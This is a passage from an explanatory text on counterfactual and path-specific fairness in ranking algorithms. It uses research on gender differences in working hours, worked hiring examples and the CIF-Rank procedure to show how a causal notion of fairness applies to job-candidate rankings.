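| Simulated candidates | 76% | 41% | 35 | 0.26w |
| Swiss jobseekers, 2020–21 | 92% | 65% | 27 | 0.20w |
| Swiss workers, 2019 | 82% | 40% | 42 | 0.31w |
| German employees, 2019 | 94% | 51% | 43 | 0.31w |
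| US workers, 2021 | 83% | 72% | 11 | 0.08w |

The link between gender and working hours runs in the same direction in every row, but it is about four times as strong in Germany as in the United States. (The definitions differ a little; for example, the German survey left out anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week.) The same ranking formula could therefore produce a large gap in one country and a small one in another. Across the European Union, men do nearly six more hours of paid work a week than women, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

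The two Swiss rows also differ from each other, perhaps because jobseekers differ from people who have jobs. Jobseekers may also ask for more hours than they want. Kopp compared the hours jobseekers told the employment service they wanted with the advertisements they clicked on, and found that both men and women looked at part-time jobs more than their stated wishes would suggest, with a larger discrepancy for men. A ranker that uses stated hours is therefore partly scoring what people think they ought to say.

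The gap also depends heavily on how finely the program measures hours. About 13 per cent of the women on Job-Room wanted between 80 and 89 per cent of a full-time job, roughly one day a week less than full-time. A yes-or-no match like the one in the simulation gives them zero points on a full-time offer, the same as someone who wants to work one day a week. A program could instead give 0.8 of the points to a person who wants 80 per cent of the hours. Given the hours Swiss jobseekers asked for, this change alone would cut the average gap on a full-time offer from 0.27w to less than half that.

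### Reasons for working part-time

Part-time hours can reflect what a person wants or what their circumstances allow. Mazei and colleagues studied the reasons people give, using a 2015 survey of 17,870 employees in which interviewers asked everyone who worked part-time for their main reason. Women in the survey worked 34.6 hours a week on average and men 43.3, a difference close to the eight hours in the earlier model of hours and scores.

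| Main reason for working part-time | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or family obligations rule out longer hours | 59% | 24% |
| No full-time job was available | 10% | 11% |
| Other reasons | 31% | 65% |

Most of the women therefore described a limit on their hours. The 31 per cent who gave other reasons may have chosen part-time work more freely, but the category is too broad to be sure. The figures for men are less precise because only 515 men in the survey worked part-time, compared with 4,074 women.

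The fact that someone needs care also doesn't explain why a particular person has to provide it. Men were more likely to cite family obligations if they were married or lived with a partner, whereas women often cited them even when unmarried. Mazei and colleagues explain such differences with social role theory, which holds that people expect women to care for others and men to earn money, and disapprove of those who do otherwise. Working hours also depend on public childcare. Only about a third of German children under three attend a day care centre, and only some kindergartens for older children are open in the afternoon. Better childcare could therefore weaken the arrow from gender to hours even if what women want stayed the same. Whether hours would be a legitimate ground for ranking people if they were freely chosen is a separate, philosophical question.

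Women and men gave different reasons for working overtime. Among employees who worked at least two extra hours a week in 2019, 46 per cent of the women and 27 per cent of the men said they often had to step in for colleagues. Men were more likely than women to want the additional income (14 per cent compared with 7 per cent). Only about 8 per cent of each sex worked overtime to advance their careers, so a program that rewards overtime as a sign of ambition would usually be wrong.

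### Overtime at short notice

How much overtime people work also depends on how their employer organises it. In *Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?*, Bolotnyy and Emanuel (2021) examined time cards from 2011 to 2017 for bus and train operators at Boston's public transit authority. Union rules there set wages by length of service, the longest-serving operators get first choice of routes, shifts and overtime, and managers have almost no say. Women's weekly earnings were still 89 per cent of men's, because men worked 83 per cent more overtime and took 49 per cent less unpaid time off.

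The difference in overtime came almost entirely from shifts offered at short notice. When the authority scheduled overtime three months ahead, men signed up for only 7 per cent more hours than women. When it offered overtime on the day or the day before, men worked almost twice as many hours as women. Unmarried women with dependants did 6 per cent less of the planned overtime than men and about 60 per cent less of the short-notice overtime.

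In a causal graph, the length of notice would be a second cause of overtime and would determine how strongly gender affects overtime. The employer controls the length of notice, so a company that ranks candidates for promotion by past overtime would be scoring them partly on its own scheduling.

The study also shows that the gender difference in a ranking can depend heavily on how working hours are measured. The authority requires all applicants to be available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Scoring the operators on declared availability would therefore show no difference between women and men, while scoring them on overtime records would show a large one. Those records exaggerate how much extra work the men did, because some of the men took unpaid leave from unpopular shifts and then made up the pay with overtime in the same week.

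In 2016 and 2017 the authority made it harder to take unpaid leave and to swap normal hours for overtime. The difference in hours between men and women narrowed, and the pay gap fell from 12 per cent to 9 and then to 6. But operators who had relied on the leave took more unexcused absences instead, for which the authority can suspend or dismiss them, and the changes hurt women more than men.

Care for dependants does not explain the whole gap, because women without dependants still earned 10 per cent less than men. The economist Claudia Goldin argued in *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014) that the pay gap between women and men is widest in jobs that reward long, unbroken hours or being on call. The transit authority rewards long hours in this way, paying one and a half times the normal wage for overtime. At $32 an hour, a 40-hour week earns $1,280 and a 48-hour week earns $1,664, which is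 30 per cent more money for 20 per cent more time. Marianne Bertrand, Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2010) also traced part of the pay gap among MBA graduates to women's shorter hours and more frequent career interruptions. Long hours therefore give men an advantage in very different occupations, including ones where women have the same qualifications.

### How recruiters react to part-time candidates

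The simulated program treats a request for part-time work the same way whether it comes from a man or a woman. Kopp found that recruiters treat the request differently depending on the jobseeker's gender. The study used clicks from 43,352 recruiters who looked through the profiles of 313,566 jobseekers on Job-Room in 2017. The site shows recruiters each person's gender and desired hours. Kopp compared people who appeared in the same search results and adjusted for everything else recruiters could see.

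Recruiters contacted men who wanted part-time work 22 per cent less often than similar men who wanted full-time work. The penalty for women was 10 per cent. As a check, Kopp compared how often recruiters contacted more than 3,900 jobseekers before and after they changed their desired hours during the study, and found much the same result.

Kopp checked characteristics that the employment service had on record but recruiters could not see, and found no sign that people who want shorter hours are less productive. The extra penalty for men was larger in regions with more traditional views, as measured by the results of a referendum on paternity leave. This suggests that some recruiters read a man's request for part-time work as a sign of something other than his availability.

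The difference in penalties is an interaction like the one in the earlier hours model, but here men face the heavier penalty. Women as a group can still lose more because many more of them want part-time work. This 27-percentage-point gap would lower women's contact rate by about 6 per cent if recruiters applied the men's penalty to them (0.27 × 22), and by about 3 per cent if recruiters applied the women's penalty (0.27 × 10). These figures are rough because the penalty also depends on how many hours a person wants.

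A ranker trained on these recruiters' decisions, with the gender column removed, could apply only one penalty to everyone who wanted the same hours. That penalty would probably fall between the recruiters' penalties for men and for women, so the ranker would penalize part-time men less than the recruiters had and part-time women more. Removing gender would end the unequal treatment of identical requests, but it could increase the mediated effect on women.

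The penalty may also help create the arrow from gender to hours. A man who expects recruiters to pass him over for wanting a four-day week has a reason to ask for five days. If many men do this, the hours in a dataset partly reflect men's responses to employers' attitudes.

### Changing people's hours instead of their gender

The labour studies discussed so far show that men's and women's hours differ and suggest why. To find out how much these differences matter for an outcome, a researcher has to estimate how the outcome would change if they disappeared. *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) does this for the gender pay gap in western Germany, using 2017 survey data on 6,182 women and 5,742 men. The women earned an average of 16.96 euros an hour and the men 21.94.

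Mediation analysis would ask what women would earn if they were men. Didden avoids this question because it is unclear what changing someone's gender would involve. It could mean changing their body, their upbringing, the roles they take on or how an employer perceives them. Didden changes the mediators instead and leaves gender as it is. The calculation for work experience goes roughly as follows:

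1. Fit a statistical model that predicts women's wages from their experience, their other job characteristics, their education, their age and their family and migration background.
2. Give each woman a new value for experience, drawn at random from the distribution among men of the same age and education.
3. Use the model to predict her wage with the new value.
4. Average the predictions over all women and compare the result with their actual average.

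The computer repeats the random draws 300 times so the result does not depend on luck. Iommi and colleagues made the same kind of change when they shifted one group's preferred hours and kept everyone's gender fixed.

Didden counted a year of part-time work as half a year of experience. By this measure, women had spent 29 per cent of their lives in work and men 42 per cent, or about 13 years and 18 years for a 44-year-old. Giving women the experience of comparable men would reduce the pay gap by 27 per cent. Giving them men's job characteristics as well, including full-time work and leading positions, would reduce it by 71 per cent. (These percentages refer to the gap in the logarithm of wages, which is standard in research on pay but does not translate directly into euros.)

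In a second set of calculations, Didden assigned both sexes the average values of the whole sample. The results differ for two meanings of working hours, full-time work and experience. Only 40 per cent of the women worked full-time, compared with 90 per cent of the men. If both groups had the overall rate of 64 per cent, the pay gap would shrink by 30 per cent, but nine tenths of this would come from lower wages for men. Equal experience would shrink the gap by 22 per cent, mainly by raising women's wages, so it would do more for an employer or a government that wanted to improve women's position as well as close the gap.

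The fall in men's wages fits Kopp's finding that recruiters penalise men more for wanting part-time work. Didden similarly mentions that employers may take a man's part-time work as a sign of low commitment. If so, the estimate depends on part-time work remaining unusual for men. If a third of men started working part-time, employers might stop drawing that conclusion, and the model cannot predict this.

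Didden's approach needs fewer assumptions than mediation analysis, but it still requires that no unmeasured factor, such as poor health, affects both the mediators and wages.

The method also applies only to groups. It gives each woman a randomly drawn amount of experience, so it can estimate how women's average wage would change but not what any one of them would earn. Applied to the eight job candidates, it could show how women's average score would change if they had men's hours, but not whether Clara, who works part-time and was not offered an interview, would have been offered one if she had been a man.

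## What counterfactual fairness requires of a ranking

Counterfactual fairness is a standard that applies to a single person. It asks, for example, whether Clara would have got an interview if she were a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* for predictions, such as an applicant's law school grades, and Yang and colleagues adapted it to rankings.

### The definition for a single score

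A score is counterfactually fair if the following holds for every person and every possible score y:

- P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Counterfactual fairness requires that, given what we know about someone, each score is as likely with their actual protected attribute as it would be with a different one.

A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value of it, and a′ is any other value. X is everything else on record, such as hours and skill, and x is this person's values for X. Ŷ(a′) is the score the person would get with attribute a′, once everything the attribute affects has changed too. The part after the bar is the same on both sides, so for a woman, the right-hand side describes that same woman as she would be if she were a man, rather than the men who actually applied.

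The definition uses probabilities because a person's record may not reveal all of their unobserved terms. Clara's record, for example, does not show whether she would work full-time as a man. The hours rule is unfair to her by this standard because she would have some chance of a higher score as a man but has none as a woman.

Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that changing everybody's gender should leave the average result unchanged. They rejected it because opposite effects on different people could cancel out, as at the start-up where gender counted against young women and older men.

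### Three steps to a counterfactual

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl apply for a job, and the program scores them with the earlier hours model, in which G is 1 for women and 0 for men:

- H = 40 − 8 × G + U
- S = H + Q − 3 × G

Ana can work 34 hours and has a skill of 22, so she scores 34 + 22 − 3 = 53. Calculating the score she would have as a man takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopted from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

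1. Infer her unobserved terms ("abduction"). The average woman in the model can work 32 hours and Ana can work 34, so her U is 2.
2. Change the attribute ("action"). Set G to 0 and leave U and her skill alone.
3. Recompute everything downstream ("prediction"). Her hours become 40 + 2 = 42, and her score becomes 42 + 22 = 64.

The program would give Ana 11 more points if she were a man, so its score is not counterfactually fair.

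Skill and U stay the same through the three steps because gender does not affect them. Any formula that uses only these two therefore gives Ana the same score as a woman and as a man. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a score is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not cause, directly or through other variables. To apply this rule, a designer has to know which variables gender affects, but not by how much. The designer may not need a complete causal graph. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that a graph with some arrows of unknown direction works just as well, as long as nothing in it affects the protected attribute and there are no hidden confounders.

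The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A score can include hours if something else in the formula cancels gender's effect on them. In the model, H + 8 × G equals 40 + U for everyone, so this score is fair:

- fair score = H + 8 × G + Q

The fair score uses gender explicitly. Without the term 8 × G, Ana would score 56 as a woman and 64 as a man, so removing gender from the program's inputs would make the score unfair.

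Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race. A linear model given both colour and race learns to discount colour for that race, which makes its predictions fair. This works only because race has no effect on accidents in the example. If the protected attribute also affected the predicted outcome, as gender may affect career success through discrimination, an ordinary model given the attribute would reproduce that effect.

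Fair predictions usually fit past outcomes less well. Kusner and colleagues predicted law students' first-year grades from a survey with 21,790 records. The typical error was 0.873 using all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 using only the parts of earlier grades and test scores that race and sex did not explain. The researchers believe that first-year grades are biased. If so, some of the added error comes from no longer predicting that bias.

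### The definition for a ranking

Yang and colleagues replace the score in the definition with a place in the list. A ranking is counterfactually fair if, for every candidate and every place k,

- P(τ(Y(a)) = k | X = x, A = a) = P(τ(Y(a′)) = k | X = x, A = a)

A ranking is counterfactually fair if, given what we know about a candidate, they are as likely to get each place in the list as they would be if their protected attribute were different.

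Y is now the score, and τ is the rule that turns scores into places in the ranking. Candidates with equal scores appear in random order, because a fixed rule for breaking ties could favour one group.

In the counterfactual where Ana is a man, her working hours depend on how the analyst has classified them, because the formula doesn't specify what happens to them. If hours are a resolving mediator, meaning the analyst accepts them as a legitimate basis for the decision, Ana keeps her 34 hours and only the three-point deduction disappears. If hours are non-resolving, the analyst recalculates them and credits her with 42. The table scores all three candidates as men.

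| Candidate | Hours | Skill | Program's score | Hours resolving | Hours non-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 | 22 | 53 (third) | 56 (second) | 64 (first) |
| Ben | 40 | 15 | 55 (second) | 55 (third) | 55 (third) |
| Carl | 38 | 19 | 57 (first) | 57 (first) | 57 (second) |

The same data yield three rankings. Two of them are counterfactually fair, each under a different reading of hours, and each fails the other's test. The ranking that treats hours as a resolving variable puts Ana second, but with a man's hours she would come first. The ranking that treats hours as non-resolving puts her first because women receive eight points for their shorter hours. If she were a man and still worked 34 hours, she would lose those points and come second.

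An employer could pass both tests by sorting on skill alone, which would put Ana first, Carl second and Ben third. Drawing lots would also pass. Counterfactual fairness therefore rules out some rankings but does not determine which of the rest is best.

### Places and scores

Ben's score is 55 in all three columns and nothing about it was unfair, yet he falls from second place to third because the program had marked Ana down. In a system that predicts each person's grades separately, correcting one prediction would leave the others unchanged. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, stresses this difference in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Predictions can be roughly independent of one another, but when places are limited, a decision about one candidate can affect the others. The original definition was never meant to handle such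 decisions.

Sorting candidates by counterfactually fair scores gives a counterfactually fair ranking, because changing someone's gender leaves every score the same. But a ranking can also be fair when the scores are not. Suppose that a program's scores for three candidates are 30 points apart, and that changing a candidate's gender would move their score by 11 points. No candidate would overtake another, so the ranking would be fair even though every score depended on gender. If the same program then scored a second group of applicants with closer scores, gender would start to affect who came first. An auditor who wants to know whether a program is safe to reuse therefore has to examine its scores as well as its rankings.

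A small unfairness in scores can also matter more in a ranking than in a prediction. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate version of the definition, which lets the actual and counterfactual scores differ by up to a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of two points and hours treated as a resolving variable, a program could give Ana 54 points when she would get 56 as a man. That would put her behind Ben, and she would miss the interview if the employer interviewed only two people.

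### Allowing some paths and not others

Full counterfactual fairness removes every effect of gender on the ranking. Treating hours as a resolving variable, so that gender's effect through hours counts as fair, relaxes this to a path-specific version that removes only the effects along paths someone has judged unfair. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as the effect along such paths, and they regard the choice of paths as specific to each field. For example, a fitness test on which men and women score differently may be a reasonable way to choose construction workers but not accountants.

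The path-specific version can distinguish two uses of the same mediator. Suppose the program adds the earlier points for experience, R = 0.25 × H, and the employer accepts only the direct use of hours. Ana then keeps her 34 hours, but her experience is recalculated from the 42 hours she would work as a man, which gives 10.5 points instead of 8.5. Her total is 34 + 22 + 10.5 = 66.5. Carl's total is also 66.5 (38 + 19 + 9.5), so a random draw decides which of them ranks higher.

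Researchers differ on whether to presume that a causal path is discriminatory when nobody has classified it. Wu and colleagues had the analyst list the suspect mediators and treated the rest as explained. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead counts every influence of a protected attribute as discriminatory unless a justified mediator carries it. Its example of a justified mediator is cultural background, through which a user's race might lead a shop to recommend chopsticks. If the analyst overlooked a mediator such as overtime, its effect would remain in the ranking under the first approach but be removed under the second.

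There are also two ways to remove an unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser change the statistical model so that the average effect along the unfair paths is zero or nearly so, then predict each person's result by averaging over the mediators on those paths. If hours were such a mediator, Ana would get no credit for being able to work two hours more than the average woman. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) instead correct each person's own values. They estimate the unobserved terms, remove gender's contribution along the unfair paths and keep the rest, which is how the three steps turned Ana's 34 hours into 42. This keeps more information about her but depends more on the equations being right.

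### Swapping the label

A simpler test is to change only the gender on an application and see whether the score moves. According to *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), the counterfactual question reduces to this swap if one ignores the connections between a person's features. Nabi and Shpitser see the same idea in experiments that send employers identical résumés under different names. The swap reveals only the direct effect, so for the original program it would show the three-point deduction but miss the eight points that come from hours.

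A label swap can make a fair score look biased. If hours are non-resolving, the fair score is H + 8 × G + Q. Changing the label on Ana's application from woman to man lowers this score from 64 to 56, so an auditor might report a bias in favour of women. This would be a mistake, because the swap leaves her hours at 34, six fewer than the average man's, whereas Ana would be able to work 42 if she were a man.

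It follows that Ana outranks a man with the same hours and skill. Silva quotes Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), who worry about the opposite outcome. They imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Someone who still gets good grades is probably exceptional, they argue, yet a counterfactually fair prediction would treat this person like an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a suitable fair score considers the grades the applicant would have had both with and without the disability. If the disability never improves anyone's grades, an applicant with it will score at least as high as an applicant without it who has the same grades.

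### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal reasoning in counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to demographic parity, which they use to mean that scores have the same distribution in every group. On average, each group's share of the first k places then equals its share of the candidates, though any single list may deviate by chance.

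Their first relevant theorem is that counterfactual fairness implies parity. A fair score depends on unobserved terms that have the same distribution in every group, so the scores do too. In the hours model with non-resolving hours, for example, the fair score is 40 + U + Q, and U and Q are distributed the same way among women and men. Adding 11 points to every woman's original score closes the average gap and gives Ana the same 64 points without using counterfactuals. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the Berkeley case if there is no confounding. The gap in admissions there would violate full counterfactual fairness even if every department treated women and men identically.

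The implication fails when a fair score may use something that differs between the groups. In the earlier applicant pool where the men were older, gender did not cause the age difference, so a counterfactually fair score could include age and leave men two points ahead. The implication also fails for the path-specific version. If hours are a resolving variable, the score H + Q is fair and men stay eight points ahead. Silva states both exceptions in general terms.

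The second theorem, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, is more contested. Rosenblatt and Witter take any score that satisfies parity and define the person's unobserved term as the score itself. The score has the same distribution in every group, as an unobserved term should. A prediction equal to the score then does not depend on gender, so it meets the definition of counterfactual fairness.

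Silva objects that calling a number an unobserved cause does not make it one. The counterexample in Silva's paper translates easily into working hours. Suppose that two different terms determine how long a person would work as a woman and as a man:

- hours as a woman = 32 + V
- hours as a man = 40 + W

If what lengthens a woman's hours is unrelated to what would lengthen them if she were a man, Ana's V of 2 gives no information about her W, which is zero on average. Adding 11 points to women's scores still produces parity and still gives Ana 64, but as a man she would score 62 + W, which is 62 on average and could be much higher or lower. The adjusted score therefore satisfies parity but not counterfactual fairness. It would satisfy both if V and W were always equal. No data can show how closely V and W are related, because nobody's hours are observed both as a woman and as a man.

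Both sides can be right about the mathematics, since they start from different situations. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a designer who has a score but no causal model and is free to build any model. Silva assumes that the model is a claim about the world. A regulator who accepted counterfactual fairness as proof of good conduct, and let each software company supply its own causal model, would therefore get demographic parity at most.

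Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three algorithms from Kusner and colleagues' paper with simpler methods, one of which shifts and stretches each group's scores to a common average and spread. Two of the simpler methods did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one of the three algorithms is meant to use only variables that race and gender do not affect, and Rosenblatt and Witter tested a version that only leaves out race and gender themselves. Silva calls these two approaches diametrically opposed.

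The simple methods also never change the order of people within a group, a property that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend. This makes a correction easier to explain to candidates, but it can preserve discrimination. For example, the earlier program deducted an extra half-point from women for each hour below 40. A woman with 30 hours and a skill of 20 scores 42, and another with 36 hours and a skill of 12 scores 43. Scored as men with the same hours, they would get 50 and 48. The penalty reversed their order, and a method that preserves the original order within each group would leave it reversed.

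### Policies that everyone would reject

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They find that when an institution adopts a causal criterion, the results for people are usually worse by everybody's standards than what the institution could have achieved without it.

Their main example is a college with limited places and 100,000 simulated applicants. Members of one racial group have had fewer educational opportunities and have lower test scores. Everyone with a stake in admissions wants more graduates, but they put different weights, from zero upwards, on admitting more students from this group. The best policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness admits every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. This policy is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that everyone with a stake would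 prefer another policy, because setting a separate cut-off score for each group can produce both more graduates and a more diverse class.

The example with eight candidates shows how the lottery, a surprising result, arises. In this setup, hours are non-resolving, and the employer gives each of the equally skilled candidates an interview with a probability that depends on their gender and hours.

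- A full-time woman would certainly work full-time as a man, so her chance must equal a full-time man's.
- A part-time man would certainly work part-time as a woman, so his chance must equal a part-time woman's.
- A part-time woman would work full-time as a man with a probability of two thirds, and part-time otherwise. Her chance must equal two thirds of a full-time man's plus one third of a part-time man's.

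Part-time men have the same chance as she does, so the third condition can hold only if full-time men have that chance too. The employer must therefore treat all four kinds of candidate alike, and may select on skill but not on hours. In the college example, test scores are the only information besides race, and race affects them, so the college has nothing to select on. If it also knew the applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select only on age.

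This argument assumes that counterfactuals are uncertain, so an applicant with a given test score could have had any other score if their race had been different. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, the college no longer needs a lottery, because it can set cut-offs that differ by that amount. In the model with Ana, gender shifts her hours by exactly eight and her score by exactly 11, so an employer could interview men with at least 60 points and women with at least 49. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant shifts to be rare in practice. The labour research supports this for hours, since a woman with small children and a woman with none would probably not gain the same number of hours if they were men.

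The broader theorem, that causally fair policies are almost always dominated, has assumptions of its own:

- Everyone with a stake agrees on which candidates are worth choosing at all, and on how to order candidates within each group. They may disagree only about how much diversity is worth.
- The value of candidates varies smoothly, with no large clusters of people who are worth exactly the same. For path-specific criteria, this must also hold for their actual and counterfactual values taken together, which rules out a constant shift in value.
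- Only the outcomes of decisions count. Nobody attaches any value to how the institution reached them.

"Almost always" has a technical meaning here: exceptions exist, but they make up a negligible part of all the possible applicant pools.

The first assumption is hard to meet in a dispute about working hours. An employer may prefer a candidate who can work 40 hours to a more skilled one who can work 30, while a works council or an equality body may prefer the more skilled candidate. They would then disagree about the order of candidates within the same gender, and the theorem would not apply to them. Someone who objects on principle to losing points for being a woman would reject the third assumption.

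Defenders can also reply that the criterion was never meant to choose a policy. Silva, discussing general misunderstandings rather than this theorem, describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that a prediction may use. An institution can then look for the most accurate prediction that passes the filter, and make the decision in a separate step that considers other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion to the decisions themselves, where it allows less scope for such aims. They propose dropping the constraint and including the value of diversity directly in the goal that the institution maximises. They concede that the institution would still have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out people's preferences.

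Another reply is that if continuing disadvantage makes students from the disadvantaged group drop out more often, the college in the example will hold that disadvantage against them by maximising graduations. Silva recognises that ignoring the disadvantage can also harm applicants. Someone admitted on a counterfactual score may struggle and lose time and money, just as Ana can still work only 34 hours when she is credited with 42. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and ranking the rest by their counterfactual scores. Institutions could also bear more of the cost when things go wrong, for example through public funds that cover part of the risk on a loan. An employer might do the equivalent by hiring Ana and paying somebody else to cover the remaining hours.

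## Computing a counterfactually fair ranking

Ana's score as a man was easy to calculate because the example included the equations. An employer has only the records of past candidates and must estimate the equations from them. *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes a procedure for estimating the equations and using them to produce a ranking. Later papers call the procedure CIF-Rank, after its software. The analyst chooses the causal graph in advance, whereas Wu and colleagues learned theirs from data.

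### The steps

With gender as the protected attribute and hours as the only mediator, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Fit two equations to the data. One predicts hours from gender, and the other predicts the score from hours and gender. The part of a person's value that an equation fails to predict is their residual, which stands in for the unobserved terms.
2. Choose a reference group, such as men, and assign every candidate to it.
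3. Set everyone's hours. If hours are a resolving mediator, people keep their actual hours. If hours are non-resolving, each person gets the hours predicted for the reference group plus their own residual.
4. Calculate each person's score from these hours and the reference group, and add their own score residual.
5. Sort the candidates by the new scores, or use the adjusted records to train a ranker.

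Given enough records from the earlier hours model, step 1 would recover the gender differences of eight hours and three points. Ana's hours residual would be 2, the same as her U, so step 3 would again credit her with 42 hours if hours are non-resolving. The employer would not need a record of her skill, because skill is unrelated to gender and hours in the model and would therefore be included in the score residual.

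Yang and colleagues prove that this ranking is counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct and the data are sufficient to estimate it. An unrecorded cause of both hours and score would violate these conditions. The proof relies on step 4, which treats all candidates as members of the same group, so a candidate's own gender no longer enters the calculation. Candidates then differ only in their residuals and, if hours are kept as a resolving mediator, in their hours.

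### Does the reference group matter?

Yang and colleagues call the choice of reference group "essentially arbitrary". The table shows why this is true of the original hours model.

| Hours | Reference group | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving | men | 64 | 55 | 57 |
| Non-resolving | women | 53 | 44 | 46 |
| Resolving | men | 56 | 55 | 57 |
| Resolving | women | 53 | 52 | 54 |

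Scoring everyone as women instead of men lowers each candidate's score by 11 points if hours are non-resolving and by three points if they are resolving. Every score drops by the same amount, so the order stays the same. This holds for any additive model, in which gender adds or subtracts a fixed number of hours and points.

The choice of reference group can matter if gender also changes how much an hour is worth. In the earlier interaction, women lost an extra half-point for each hour below 40, so an hour is worth 1 point to a man and 1.5 to a woman. If hours are resolving and men are the reference group, Carl scores 57, Ana 56 and Ben 55. With women as the reference group, Carl scores 53, Ben 52 and Ana 50. Ana drops from second to third, so she loses her interview if the employer interviews two people.

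Both rankings are counterfactually fair, because each applies one formula to everybody. But an analyst who regards the extra penalty as discrimination has a good reason to choose men as the reference group, since choosing women extends the penalty to all three candidates. Yang and colleagues use the most disadvantaged group as the reference in their experiments, but their equations include no interaction between a protected attribute and a mediator, so this problem does not arise. They also suggest averaging each person's scores over all possible groups, which here would put Ana half a point behind Ben.

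### Two protected attributes

CIF-Rank can handle several protected attributes at once. This matters because a ranking can look fair by gender and by race separately but still exclude people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If two White women and two Black men take the first four places, half of those places go to women and half to Black candidates, but none go to Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw drew attention to such cases in 1989, and researchers call the overlapping groups intersectional.

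With R for race, X for the mediator and Y for the score, Yang and colleagues use an equation of this form:

- Y = a + b × X + c × G + d × R + e × G × R + residual

The score depends on the mediator, gender, race, and an extra term that applies only to people disadvantaged by both gender and race. A second equation predicts the mediator from gender and race in the same way.

The analyst can also treat a mediator as resolving for one attribute and non-resolving for another. Suppose that employers have given Black workers shorter contracts, and that this lowers the hours on their records by four on average:

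- H = 40 − 8 × G − 4 × R + U

Dina, a Black woman, has 30 recorded hours, so her U is 2. An employer might accept gender differences in hours but not racial ones. In that case, with White men as the reference group, step 3 changes her race to White in the equation for hours but keeps her gender the same, which gives her 34 hours.

| Hours are resolving for | Hours credited to Dina |
|---|---|
| gender and race | 30 |
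| gender only | 34 |
| race only | 38 |
| neither | 42 |

In the score equation, the analyst changes both attributes in every case, which removes the direct effects of gender and race.

In these mixed cases, the choice of reference group matters in another way. If being a Black woman reduced hours by three more than the separate effects of gender and race combined, and hours were resolving for gender only, men would keep an eight-hour lead over women with a White reference group and an 11-hour lead with a Black one.

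### The moving company

To test the procedure, Yang and colleagues simulated 2,000 people applying to a moving company, which scores them partly on how much they can lift. Women make up 37 per cent of the applicants, as do Black people, and gender and race are independent. The arrows in the graph have these strengths:

- gender → lifting ability: 1
- race → lifting ability: 0
- lifting ability → score: 0.8
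- gender → score: 0.12
- race → score: 0.08

All the effects of gender and race disadvantage women and Black applicants. The total effect of gender is 1 × 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92, of which 87 per cent passes through lifting ability. Race has only a direct effect. The table compares the groups' shares of the applicants with their shares of the top 50, 100 and 200 places in the original ranking.

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of top places |
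|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 62–64% |
| Black men | 23% | 27–28% |
| White women | 23% | 6% |
| Black women | 14% | 3–9% |

The company may be able to argue that the job requires lifting, so Yang and colleagues treat lifting ability as resolving. In the new ranking, White men's share of the top places is only slightly larger than their share of the applicants. Black men get about 35 per cent of the top places, one and a half times their share of the applicants. Women get less than a quarter, because the procedure keeps the large effect of lifting ability.

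The correction for Black men is larger than the model implies. Race does not affect lifting ability in the simulation, so Black and White men should do equally well once the procedure removes the direct effect of race. An overestimate of that effect in step 1 would explain the difference. The procedure can therefore overcorrect even with simulated data and the correct graph.

Yang and colleagues also tried a quota, which sorts Black and White applicants separately and gives each group its share of the places. This closes the gap between the races but does not correct any others. When the simulation included age as a third attribute, older applicants' chances fell sharply from around age 50 under the race quota, while CIF-Rank largely removed the effect of age.

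The researchers measure the utility loss of a fair ranking by adding up the original scores of the people in the top k places and comparing the sum with the highest possible one. Suppose an employer interviews Carl and Ana, with original scores of 57 and 53, instead of Carl and Ben, with 57 and 55. The utility loss is 1 − 110/112, or 1.8 per cent. For the moving company, the published paper reports a loss of at most 1 per cent, compared with almost nothing for the race quota. (The 2020 preprint gave 3 to 4 per cent.) This measure treats the original scores as correct, so even removing a discriminatory deduction counts as a loss.

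Another variant in the preprint by Yang and colleagues gives Black applicants slightly greater lifting ability, perhaps from experience in similar jobs. The new arrow from race to lifting ability has a strength of 0.1, so it adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 points to their scores, which exactly offsets the direct effect of race. If lifting ability is resolving, CIF-Rank removes the direct deduction for race and lets Black applicants keep their advantage in lifting. If it is non-resolving, CIF-Rank removes both effects, and race still makes no net difference. Treating a mediator as resolving can therefore help a disadvantaged group when the mediator favours that group.

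### Prior arrests in COMPAS

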